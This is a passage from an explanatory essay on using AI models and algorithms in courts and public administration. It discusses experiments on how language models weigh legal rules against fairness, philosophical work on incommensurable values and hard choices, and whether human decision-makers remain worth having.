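Posner and Saran doubt that a South Dakota court has to apply the law of the shared home state. The materials that the judges received allow for other considerations, even the court's view of which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the rented car and the hospital treatment were all there, and considered the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. If the standard permits that choice, he or she was using discretion and did not break the law. (The same opinion suggested that the driver had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, when in fact he had lived there all his life.)

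Some of the judges may have been trying to avoid the cap. If they had all followed the law as the experiment defined it, 46% would have applied the cap, but only 31% did. Two of the three judges who broke the Wyoming rule cited a public policy exception to avoid the cap. Opposition to caps would not be unusual among judges, since fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, including Kansas's in 2019, soon after the judges took part in the experiment.

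However, many departures were simple mistakes. The driver moved to another state after the accident, but the legal test is where people lived when it happened. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states.

The direction of the judges' departures from the expected answer helps separate error from dislike of the cap. Careless judges should err about equally often in both directions, while judges who dislike the cap should depart mainly to avoid it. In South Dakota, 17 of 23 judges avoided the cap when the expected answer was to apply it, and 9 of 25 applied it when the expected answer was not to. The samples are small, but the judges seem both to have made many errors and to have preferred compensating the victim in full.

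The judges' written reasons don't settle the question. None of the 17 who avoided the cap mentioned it. In the war-crimes experiment, no judge mentioned sympathy, although it clearly affected their decisions. Three of the 31 reached a result that contradicted their own reasoning.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o cannot be a better judge than the professionals, because it decided like law students and nobody thinks that students would make better judges. Posner made the same point in a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument is weak because experience can make a judge careless or overconfident as well as teach her when a rule will do harm. The judges in the war-crimes experiment upheld the remorseful man's conviction more often when the earlier ruling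 was against it than when the ruling supported it, which is hard to explain as a lesson of experience.

Judges who have good reasons for departing from a rule may still depart from it in the wrong cases. Suppose that a rule produces an unjust result in 5 of every 100 cases, and that judges depart from it in 23 of every 100, as they did under the Wyoming rule. Even if they correct all five injustices, they also make 18 mistaken departures. A formalist machine would leave all five injustices in place but make no mistaken departures. Which is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, as in a bail decision.

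### Law or justice on request

GPT-5 and GPT-4o were playing a judge, and a model in that role may set fairness aside because it has learned that judges are supposed to. It helps to compare what models do when someone asks them explicitly for law or for justice, as Katz and Zamir (2026) did in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short cases in which a rule conflicted with fairness, and compared the answers with those of lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

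The models largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their reasons, when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. The people balanced the two. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference to the models. They became somewhat less formalist when the researchers asked them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, although neither request had brought GPT-4o closer to the judges' concern with sympathy in the war-crimes appeal.

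The models could evidently use the facts that made a result unfair, since they decided by those facts when told to do justice. They could also apply the rule. But they did not give some weight to each, as most legal systems expect of an official with discretion. This isn't obviously a lack of ability. The models applied the law when asked to, and one could say that the people were the ones who failed to follow instructions. Still, the people's behaviour is closer to what a benefits office needs, because a claimant's case rarely comes with instructions on whether to apply the law or do justice.

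The instruction is therefore a policy decision for a government. An agency that writes "apply the regulations" at the top of its prompt will refuse claims it would have granted had it written "reach a fair result". One sentence, perhaps written by a contractor, could decide thousands of cases, as a programmer's choice of boxes did in the older systems.

Researchers offer several explanations of why models lean towards formalism. One is that models learn law from published opinions and textbooks, which present judges as only applying rules. Posner calls this the "official story". The judges in the war-crimes experiment acted on sympathy but left it out of their written reasons. If judges do the same in real cases, a model trained on their opinions has little chance to learn how sympathy affects decisions. Another explanation is that developers train models to respect the rule of law. A third,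 suggested by Katz and Zamir's results, is that the models were prompted to be formalist.

If the prompt is the cause, an agency can change it in an afternoon. If the cause is later training by the developer, the next version of the model may behave differently without warning. If the cause lies in the texts, a court might need records of judges' real reasons for their decisions, which few judges would want to supply.

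A related experiment suggests that the tendency to apply rules strictly extends beyond courts. In Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, the legal scholar Ori Katz describes research on contracts in which one side falls into hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

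### The same sum, different advice

Suppose a carpenter agrees to build a cupboard and then gets a better-paid offer for the same week. She could take it, pay her first customer for everything he loses, and still earn more. Some lawyers think she should, because they see a contract as only a choice between performing and paying compensation. Others think she made a promise and ought to keep it.

Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* summarises an experiment on this question that he ran with Matthew Krzus for Filevine, a legal software company. They collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models. Every model correctly calculated that breaking a contract would be profitable once a new offer reached about $2,001. Yet given the same facts, GPT-5 advised breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time.

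This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that models can agree on the calculation but differ in normative judgement, here over whether a promise should count for something beyond the money. The "official story" cannot easily explain the difference, because the models were presumably trained on many of the same books and judgments. Their developers' later choices are a more likely cause, as Rizner suggests, although the experiment did not test this.

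Telling a model to act as the client's attorney affected the advice differently depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often, while GPT-5 already recommended breach every time and did not change. A clause that fixed the damages in advance made the models recommend breach 8.9 points more often on average. People react to such clauses in the same way, apparently because a stated price makes breaking the promise seem acceptable.

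An agency that picks a model because it is cheap or scores well on a legal exam is therefore also choosing an answer to questions like this one. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which model and prompt they used and check important advice against several systems. As a developer of legal software, Rizner has an interest in this advice, but it is still sensible, because if three models do the same arithmetic but give different answers, the person comparing them at least learns that there was a choice to make.

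### Is consistency a virtue?

Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges set sentences in two fictional criminal cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences again varied far less, and they were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

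That conclusion depends heavily on the standard used to measure accuracy. Suppose five judges choose sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that gave every offender 5 years, without reading the file, would differ from it by only one year. The program is more accurate than the judges if the right sentence is 6 years, but if the right sentence is 10 years, the program is wrong by 5 years and the judges by 4 on average. Closeness to the average is a good sign only if the judges as a group are roughly right, and no later event can show whether they are.

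An offender still gains something if his sentence doesn't depend on which judge is on duty or how the local football team did that weekend. But *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* finds that models, although they decide more consistently than people, show biases similar to those of human jurors.

Language models may not be consistent in every kind of decision. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models on short cases, running each version ten times. In a discrimination case, the damages that ChatGPT 5 Thinking awarded ranged from $8 million to $35 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $20 million to $325 million. Some of that spread reflects the employer's prestige, which Liu varied and the models should have ignored. The study is small, but it suggests that a model's answers may vary much more for sums of money than for prison terms, which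 have a familiar range.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. One American appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider, 2025) tested models on such questions about how ordinary speakers would understand a legal text, and found that the models' answers were not stable. A model that gives the same answer 25 times in a row may therefore give a different one when someone rephrases the question.

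A model's decision may also change with the quality of the argument. Suttle and David Lillis took appeals on which real judges had disagreed and had four models of varying quality act as advocates, writing arguments for each side. They assigned the advocates to sides at random and had 20 model set-ups judge the appeals, 24,000 times in all. All 20 favoured the stronger advocates. The best advocate beat the worst between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

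Judges should respond to good arguments, and these cases had reasonable arguments on both sides, so some effect is appropriate. The experiment included no human judges, who may be just as easy to persuade. The result is still a concern for benefit appeals, where claimants write their own explanations and the agency's lawyers write the reply. A formalist program's decision would at least not depend on how well each side writes.

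### Later models

The newest models in the experiments on law and fairness above were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, so the results describe the models tested and don't establish a limit on what language models can do. In the car-accident case, the newest models followed the law most closely. Posner and Saran see a clear direction towards error-free formalism, but two leading models on one legal problem are weak evidence of a trend.

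Models have become better at explaining the law. Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors compare answers to 40 questions about contracts without knowing which were written by colleagues and which by Google's models. The professors preferred the AI answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). Long assignments remained harder for models in *LegalReasonBench*, a test by the AI company micro1. In the original results, which covered late-2026 models, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.6%, and no model met every criterion on any assignment. The company has since added results for newer models. Neither test measures whether a model gives fairness the right weight against a rule.

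Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) describes a study of whether chatbots' judgements of what a reasonable person would do match people's. Courts use the "reasonable person" standard in cases about accidents, contracts and crimes. The chatbots did well in some areas but "showed worrisome trends" in others.

A researcher could test whether a model weighs a rule against the facts of a case by varying the facts gradually. For example, a brother in South Africa might send R700 once for school shoes, R700 every month, or R7,000. A model that only applies the rule would treat every deposit as income, and one that considers only fairness might ignore deposits altogether. A model that weighs the two would change its answer at some point as the payments became larger or more regular. The model should receive the same instructions as an official, including the regulation, its purpose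 and any discretion the law allows.

Such a test could show that a model is sensitive to the right facts, but someone would still have to decide where the answer should change. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement, so a model cannot turn it into a purely factual question. Whether a brother's gift is "income" depends partly on what the grant is for and how much hardship the state will tolerate to keep its budget down. A better model might make that trade-off more skilfully than an official, but it could not avoid the trade-off by looking up the definition of "income".

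## Can public values be put on one scale?

An expected-utility calculation can weigh a family's hardship against the grant budget only if hardship, money and everything else the government cares about can be measured on one scale. This requires completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Many philosophers doubt that public values meet this condition. If they are right, there may be no correct weights for an optimising government to use.

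*Incommensurability* is the lack of a common scale for measuring two values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy lack one. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), a designer who builds a utility function for such values has to weight them arbitrarily, let their ranking change with the context until it becomes circular, or leave some out and call the result complete.

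A choice between incommensurable things can still be easy. No unit measures the value of both a hospital and a bandstand, but if a town has a cholera outbreak and money for only one of them, the hospital is clearly the better choice. The threat to decision theory comes from a smaller class of choices, in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good either.

### A clinic or a library

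Suppose a council has one empty building and can turn it into a clinic or a library. The councillors have read the studies and argued for a month, and they think neither would be better for the town. Perhaps the two are equally good, in which case the council could toss a coin. Philosophers use the *small-improvement argument* to show that they are not:

1. Neither the clinic nor the library is better for the town.
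2. An improved clinic, which also opens at weekends, is better than the plain clinic.
3. The improved clinic is still not better than the library.
4. If the clinic and the library were equally good, anything better than the clinic would also be better than the library. The improved clinic is better than the clinic but not better than the library, so the two are not equally good.

Suppose neither a clinic nor a library is better than the other, and a slightly improved clinic is still not better than the library. No pair of numbers can represent this. If the clinic and the library both score 70, the improved clinic must score more than 70, which ranks it above the library. If their scores differ, the one with the higher score was already better before the improvement.

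The first and third steps are judgements, and a councillor could reject either. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) cites evidence that people do make such judgements. She also points out that the standard of comparison must stay the same throughout. The argument fails if the councillors think only about health in the second step and about the whole town in the third.

### Parity and commitment

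Some philosophers conclude that options like these cannot be compared at all. Chang thinks they can, even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls this relation *parity*, and the clinic and the library may be on a par. Parity arises when two options differ greatly in kind but are roughly similar in overall value. For example, a teacher might give a B both to an original but badly developed essay and to a solid, well-written one that only repeats the lectures, without thinking them exactly equal.

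The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out Chang's argument that such options are comparable. In the council's case, the argument starts with a library so bad that the clinic is clearly better. Someone then improves the library shelf by shelf until it is the one the council has in mind. Chang thinks that no single small improvement could make two comparable things incomparable, so the clinic and the finished library must be comparable too. Critics suspect that the argument is a version of the heap puzzle, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does.

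If the clinic and the library are on a par, more evidence will not show which to build. Chang holds that a person settles such a choice by *commitment*. The person puts her will behind some feature of one option, which gives her a reason to choose it that she did not have before. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to a life of intellectual excitement and so make philosophy the better career for her. She can also drift, which means choosing one option without committing to it.

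This is plausible for careers, because the person who commits is the one who lives with the result. It is less plausible for a council, because people expect a public decision to have some agreement behind it and to last. In Chang's account, a commitment needs nobody else's agreement, and the person can undo it a moment later. A resident who wanted the library can ask why the councillors' will gives her any reason to accept the clinic, and the result of a fair vote would be a better answer than a theory of the will.

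### Can a machine recognise a hard choice?

Chang calls choices between options on a par *hard choices*, and thinks that machines which decide for people should face them too. In *Human in the Loop!*, she expects that technology may one day help governments to set taxes and distribute health care, and proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person when one arises. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports that she thinks current systems "simply force a solution" instead.

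Chang does not think it would be enough for a program to predict what the council would commit to. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the reason is that a commitment changes what people value only if they actually make it. A program that builds the clinic because it expects the council to commit to health would act on a priority the council does not yet have.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project led by Chang to build systems of this kind. In recruitment, for example, the program would flag a hard choice between two candidates. The hiring committee would then say which values matter most, and its answer would also affect how the program ranks later candidates. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it cannot show whether the idea would work in a benefits office.

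Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that parity sets a permanent limit on what AI can decide. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a system that ranks options by number cannot represent parity.

Goodman's main example is the choice of a definition of fairness. Suppose a risk score gives 50 of 100 defendants from the north of a city a 60% chance of offending and the other 50 a 20% chance. In the south, it gives 20 of 100 defendants a 60% chance and the other 80 a 20% chance. The score is fair in one sense, because it is accurate for both groups. But if the court jails everyone rated at 60%, it jails a third of the northerners who would not have offended (20 of 60) and only a ninth of such southerners (8 of 72). Goodman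 cites a proof that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict in almost all cases, and concludes that the definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one.

The conclusion does not follow from the proof, because two definitions can conflict even when one is better for the purpose. Goodman's limit applies only to choosing the definition. Goodman accepts that a machine can use the definition once people have chosen it.

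The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks Chang and Goodman raise an important question but do not look closely enough at how the systems work. Wang examines the two main ways engineers build a system with several aims. One is to give each aim a weight and add up the scores, which always produces a winner or a tie. The other is to keep every option that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other option is better in one respect without being worse in another.

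Researchers used the second method to study how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but livers deteriorate on long journeys. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible policies, plotted deaths against regional inequality and other results, and left the choice among the Pareto-optimal policies to transplant policymakers.

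This is a sensible division of labour, but the method does not identify the hard choices. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, so both are Pareto optimal, though nobody would find the choice hard. The method also cannot distinguish two equally good options from two that are not equal even though neither is better. Wang calls this the *Identification Problem*.

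Wang accepts that language models can call a choice hard and explain why, but regards this as playing the part of a decision-maker. Wang argues that no study has shown that a model can tell a hard choice from a tie or from uncertainty. A researcher could use the small-improvement argument to test a model, asking it to compare the library first with the clinic and then with the improved clinic. Wang would answer that behaviour alone cannot show whether the model can tell these apart, but the same applies to the councillors, whose month of argument could also have come from uncertainty.

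A system that could identify hard choices would still face what Wang calls the *Resolution Problem*. In Wang's account, an agent resolves a hard choice by rethinking its aims and coming to prefer one option. No known technology lets a machine do this as people do, because even systems that modify their own objectives work within a framework that people designed. Wang is unsure whether anyone should try to develop such technology, since a machine might revise its aims in ways nobody wanted. But Wang also doubts that a machine should always refer hard choices to a person. Doing so would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, for example, and people have long used ordinary computer programs that could not recognise hard choices.

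### Tasioulas on preferences, procedures and participation

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) criticises the aim of satisfying people's preferences as fully as possible, which he thinks is close to a default among leading figures in AI. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, also finds this aim in common training methods, including those that use people's ratings of a model's answers. Tasioulas objects that, if this were the only aim, it could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions as long as enough bloodthirsty Romans wanted it. Preferences can also come from prejudice, false information or oppression. For example, a woman may ask the state for very little because she has learned to expect nothing from it.

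These are good objections to a government that only adds up what people want. They do not refute decision theory, because a utility can represent anything a decision-maker cares about, including rights and the interests of people who ask for little. Tasioulas's other arguments are more fundamental because they apply whatever the utilities represent.

Tasioulas thinks there are many values with no common scale, so a decision often has several acceptable answers and no best one. He applies this to bail. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors treat differences between judges as "noise" and bail as essentially a prediction about the defendant. Tasioulas replies that judges also have to consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the defendant's family. Two judges could weigh these differently and both be reasonable, so some of what looks like noise may be acceptable.

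The court studies suggest that different views of what matters explain only some of the variation between judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges became stricter after another judge's defendant was arrested for a violent crime, which is hard to defend as a different view of what matters. The Virginia judges who were lenient with young offenders are a better example of such a view. Tasioulas recognises that even acceptable variation conflicts with the principle of treating like cases alike, and doubts that this conflict has a single best solution either.

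Tasioulas's second argument is that procedures matter as well as results. A patient may want the most accurate cancer diagnosis and not mind whether a person or a machine makes it. He thinks criminal sentencing is different, and that something valuable would be lost if a machine did it, even if the machine were less biased than a judge.

The third concerns participation. Tasioulas argues that companies, officials and politicians now choose most of the values in AI systems, often with little democratic control. His pluralism makes this more serious, because if several ways of weighting health and learning are reasonable, expertise cannot determine which to use. It then matters much more who chooses than it would if the right weights were facts that experts could look for with little help from the public.

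### Vagueness or ignorance?

All of this assumes that some public choices are hard in Chang's sense. But one building might do the town more good than the other, and the councillors might not have been able to find out which in a month of argument. In that case, the first step of the small-improvement argument is false.

Chang replies that a choice can be hard even when the person choosing knows everything relevant. Someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie is the authority on which she enjoys more. She may find neither better, and still find neither better after the cook adds whipped cream to the pie. The example is convincing for desserts, but nobody has the same authority on what is good for a town, which depends partly on how many illnesses a clinic would prevent over twenty years. Chang also argues that people can be certain enough, for practical purposes, that neither option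 is better, but accepts that such certainty is harder to reach as the stakes rise.

Another possibility is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the clinic is better than the library. *The small improvement argument* (Espinoza, 2008) points out that the argument in its title cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from real incomparability. The philosopher John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness leaves no room for cases where neither option is better and the two are not equal, but his argument depends on a principle to which several philosophers have found counterexamples.

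Chang answers that people may settle a vague case arbitrarily, by tightening the definition or tossing a coin, but that the nature of a hard choice rules this out. Wang disagrees and thinks a coin toss is a perfectly good way to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang's answer therefore relies on a judgement about coin tosses that not all believers in hard choices share.

Another study may be worth paying for if the council lacks information, but it will not settle the matter if the options are on a par or the comparison is vague. Once further studies stop helping, the council has to choose for itself, whichever theory in this dispute is true.

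The choice does not show that the council had a complete ranking all along. A councillor who has to tick "clinic" or "library" on a form may prefer the one she ticks, or she may have picked it at random or talked herself into it. Developers often train AI systems on forced choices like this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the practice because it prevents people from answering that they cannot compare the options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that when a person's own values conflict, she may be unable to give an answer with any moral authority.

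### Several scales instead of one

Decision theory can work without completeness. The economist Robert Aumann studied expected utility without it in 1962, and later theorists proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that meet the other conditions. One gamble is then at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree about which gamble has the higher expected utility, the two gambles are unranked.

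Wang suggests building AI systems on this principle. The system would contain several scoring models, each with a different but reasonable set of weights, and would rank one option above another only if every model scored it higher. Wang has not tested the idea, but the council's choice shows how it would work. Suppose the clinic scores 10 for health and 2 for learning, and the library scores 2 and 10. The councillors agree that health should count for between 40% and 60% of the total, and see no reason to favour any weight within that range.

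| Option | Score if health counts for 60% | Score if health counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Improved clinic | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Clinic with an operating theatre | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Library | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Car park | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The improved clinic beats the plain one at both weights but beats the library at only one of them, as in the small-improvement argument. A large enough improvement settles the choice, since the clinic with an operating theatre beats the library at every weight in the range. If that version is too expensive, a program can still rule out the plain clinic and the car park, and report that neither the improved clinic nor the library is better at every weight. This solves much of the Identification Problem. It also answers Goodman's claim that a machine cannot accommodate such cases, because the system as a whole does not have to produce a single number,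 even though each model in it does.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice is justified if no available option is better. This lets the council choose either the improved clinic or the library, but a series of such choices can leave the town with something worse than it first planned. For example, one council could plan the improved clinic and then switch to the library, and the next could switch from the library to the plain clinic. A program could avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has given up and rejecting anything worse. Broome thinks that people may reverse an earlier choice if they disown it, and newly elected councils often disown their predecessors' choices.

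The rule also allows some odd compromises. Suppose the choice is between the plain clinic, the library and a building with a bit of both that scores 5.5 at every weight. Neither rival beats the mixed building at every weight, so the council may choose it. But at every weight, either the clinic or the library scores at least 6. A stricter rule would allow only options that come first at some weight in the range, which would rule out the mixed building. The right rule depends on whether a compromise that nobody ranks first can still be a good decision.

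### Lives and money

Defenders of a single scale can point out that governments already trade lives against money. Transport departments in Britain and the United States publish a value for preventing a death and use it to decide which safety measures are worth the cost. A government that refuses to state such a figure still makes these trades whenever it sets a budget, and may make them badly.

Suppose that crash barriers on roads prevent one death for every $1 million, and a new signalling system on the railways prevents one for every $20 million. A government that splits $120 million equally between them prevents 60 deaths on the roads and 3 on the railways. If it spent all the money on barriers, and had enough dangerous roads to put them on, it would prevent 120 deaths, 57 more than with the equal split.

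Both plans cost the same, so comparing them does not require putting a price on life. Even someone who thinks that lives and money have no common scale should prefer preventing 120 deaths to preventing 63. A stated rate is useful because the roads department and the railways department have separate budgets and may never compare their plans. If the government tells both to fund anything that prevents a death for less than $5 million, money will go to the barriers and not to the signals. A rate of $3 million or $15 million would have the same effect here, so it matters more that both departments use the same rate than exactly what the rate is. The exact rate does matter for a measure that costs $8 million per death prevented, and the example does not show how to find the correct one.

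Some people would say that railway deaths are worse than road deaths, because passengers cannot control the risk and one crash can kill many of them. Suppose reasonable people disagree about how much worse, with views ranging from equally bad to three times as bad. Spending $20 million on signals then does at most as much good as preventing three road deaths, while spending it on barriers prevents twenty. The barriers do more good at every weight in that range, so disagreement about the weights does not justify splitting the money equally.

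A government's choices can also reveal the rates at which it trades one value against another. *Ethics2vec* (2025) proposes inferring an automated system's values by assuming that its decisions are the best ones under some set of weights and working out what those weights could be. A government that pays $20 million to prevent a death on the railways but will not pay $1 million to prevent one on the roads cannot be using a single value for both. Its spending on one project would reveal much less, because it might have picked arbitrarily between two options when neither was better and they were not equal.

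Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that widespread incommensurability makes cost-benefit analysis inaccurate at best and fundamentally misguided at worst. Chang's objection covers the calculations health services use to ration treatment by the years of healthy life it adds. The objection is reasonable if officials claim to have measured what a life is worth, but weaker if they use a value for a life to stop one department from spending twenty times as much as another to prevent the same harm.

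The philosopher Joseph Raz raised a different worry, that comparing some things damages them. He thought that a person who would put a price on a month away from his spouse lacks something that companionship requires. Citizens might feel similarly about a government that puts a price on their lives. But a husband can refuse to consider an offer of money for a month away, while a government with a limited budget has to decide which safety measures to fund.

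### A range of cost ratios

The same method applies to the copper-pipe defendant. Suppose reasonable people in his county think a missed offence is between two and ten times as bad as a needless detention, and they can't narrow this range by argument. The risk threshold for detention is then between 9% and 33%. Whichever ratio in the range the court uses, it would release a defendant with a 5% risk and detain one with a 50% risk.

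At 20%, however, the man goes home if the ratio is three and stays in jail if it is six. Critics of a single scale are right that the court cannot settle this case by calculation. But if each judge chose her own ratio, the man's liberty would depend on which judge he got. A legislature could instead choose one ratio after a public debate, and a program could apply it to everyone. The ratio would be a political decision that voters could reverse, and officials would be wrong to present it as a measurement.

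Somebody has to set the two ends of the range, and those are open to dispute as well. No range would satisfy the critics who object to jailing anyone based on a forecast.

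## Is a human decision worth having when it is less accurate?

Suppose a legislature sets the cost ratio for bail, and a program that forecasts better than the judges applies it to everyone, including the copper-pipe defendant. Fewer people are jailed needlessly and fewer offend on release than if the judges had decided. Several legal scholars and philosophers think the defendant still loses something when no person decides his case. They disagree about what he loses: an explanation he could argue with, somebody who has to answer for the decision, attention to him as an individual, or a decision made for the right kind of reason.

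### An explanation he could argue with

In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, Bell (2021) argues that good predictions are not enough for American administrative law. Under that law, agencies are supposed to judge people individually by announced criteria, make rules that are sensibly linked to their aims, and let courts and the public examine their decisions. Bell imagines an agency discovering that accidents among long-distance truck drivers correlate with credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. Refusing licences on that basis could make the roads safer, but a rejected driver would have nothing useful to dispute. He could raise his credit score without becoming a better driver, and he could not change his family history.

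Bell expects courts to strike down such a rule unless the agency can explain the connection. He cites a 1998 Supreme Court case about the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees dealings between American employers and unions. The board's announced rule let an employer refuse to bargain with a union if it reasonably doubted that most workers still supported it. In practice, the board made employers prove that the union had lost its majority. The Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another, however consistently it does so. Bell thinks a learning algorithm has the same fault, because it derives a standard from data and applies it to everyone, though nobody announced it.

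This is a good objection to an opaque model, but a much weaker one to a points score like Dane County's, which anyone can read. Rules that people write can also be hard on individuals. In 1960 the US aviation authority barred airline pilots from flying after they turned 60, because heart attacks become more common with age. This grounded many pilots whose risk was very low, but they could at least understand the reason for the rule and campaign against it.

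Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that the demand for reasons justifies requiring a human decision-maker. Officials often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and a defendant may find criminal procedure as baffling as any algorithm. An algorithm's designers also have reasons, and because they write them into the code beforehand, nobody can adjust them later to suit a particular case.

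These replies are weaker where the law already requires reasons, as American bail law does. The designers' reasons also do not help someone whose own record is wrong. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, so she could not get federal housing assistance. Nobody noticed the error until one conscientious person looked into it.

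Taylor needed somebody to tell her what the check had found and to correct it. That person did not have to decide her claim, because the program could have run again on the right record. So explanations that can change the result require staff who can see the file and have the power to fix it, but they don't always require an official to make the decision.

A hearing may change the outcome when someone has information that fits no field on the form, like the news about the defendant's brother. Huq answers that it cannot when the law lists the relevant facts in advance, as a speed limit does, because no other facts matter. This is true of speed limits, but South Africa's rule on "income" also seemed to list the relevant facts in advance, until a court had to decide whether a gift from a brother counted.

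In *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Frost (2024) describes an agency's officials as a community whose members argue with one another and with elected politicians, drawing partly on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. These arguments let the agency keep track of how a divided public sees its own interests. Frost calls this quality "publicness" and argues that machine learning weakens it, even if engineers remove the bias from their models and make them easy to understand.

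Officials' shared knowledge is not always worth keeping, though, as the old Dutch assumption about women students and sewing shows. An agency can also keep debating its rules while software applies them, but its staff will have less to draw on if they no longer see any cases. Huq recognises that officials who decide cases also leave room for the law to develop, but he thinks other institutions could provide this benefit.

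### Somebody to answer for it

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that bureaucracies depend on people who mind being punished. Officials care about their promotions, their income and staying out of prison, so their superiors, and ultimately the voters, have ways to make them follow the law. Punishing a program that jails the wrong man is pointless, because it doesn't care about any of these things. When an agency starts using a program, the caseworker may blame the software, the supplier may blame the data, and the minister may blame the caseworker. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost this way an *ethics sink*.

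They argue that AI does not have to create an ethics sink. Ethics sinks come from decisions about how to build the system and organise the agency around it, so an agency that ends up with one has been negligent. They set three conditions for using AI. The agency must keep clear and fair lines of human accountability. Staff who work with the system must be able to verify that it works correctly. And the agency should not use AI where it would damage its democratic legitimacy or its long-term ability to serve the public.

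Robodebt supports the view that the organisation matters more than the software. Lawyers, managers and ministers were involved throughout, and for years none of them took responsibility for the false debts. A human decision can also be an ethics sink if an official must approve hundreds of scores a day without time to check them.

It is harder to design an automated system so that someone can answer for a single decision. A director can answer for a program's error rate, and a minister can dismiss her if it is too high. But if a defendant asks why he in particular is in jail, she can only repeat the program's output. A judge can tell him why she jailed him, and she has to face him when she does. How much this is worth depends on how judges use the opportunity, and those in the mid-Atlantic city made little use of their short video hearings.

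Schmitz and Bryson accept that even careful automation can have drawbacks. Like Vredenburgh, they worry that it makes an agency's moral outlook more uniform, and they add that an agency with fewer independent-minded officials may be less able to resist extreme policies. More accurate decisions would not remove this worry, because a government with an extreme policy would want that policy carried out accurately.

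### Judged by other people's records

The program's figure of 20% describes how other men behaved, and the defendant may feel that he is in jail for what they did. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on numerical data, and that leaving out everything else changes the nature of the decision.

The usual reply is that officials generalise too, as the judge does about younger brothers. Huq adds that a program can consider individual evidence, while an official may rely on statistics. He finds one version of the complaint more persuasive, and explains it with an example based on the philosopher Martin Smith's work.

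A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who knows this, is out and infers that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both have good grounds for their belief, but if the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed, while the owner would still have believed it was blue.

Suppose an agency fines everyone in a group because nine out of ten of its members cheat. The fine gives nobody in the group a reason to be honest, because honest members pay it too. They would have a reason if the agency fined only those it could show had cheated. Statistics about other people are therefore a poor basis for deciding what someone has already done, but a reasonable basis for forecasting what they will do, which nobody can have witnessed yet.

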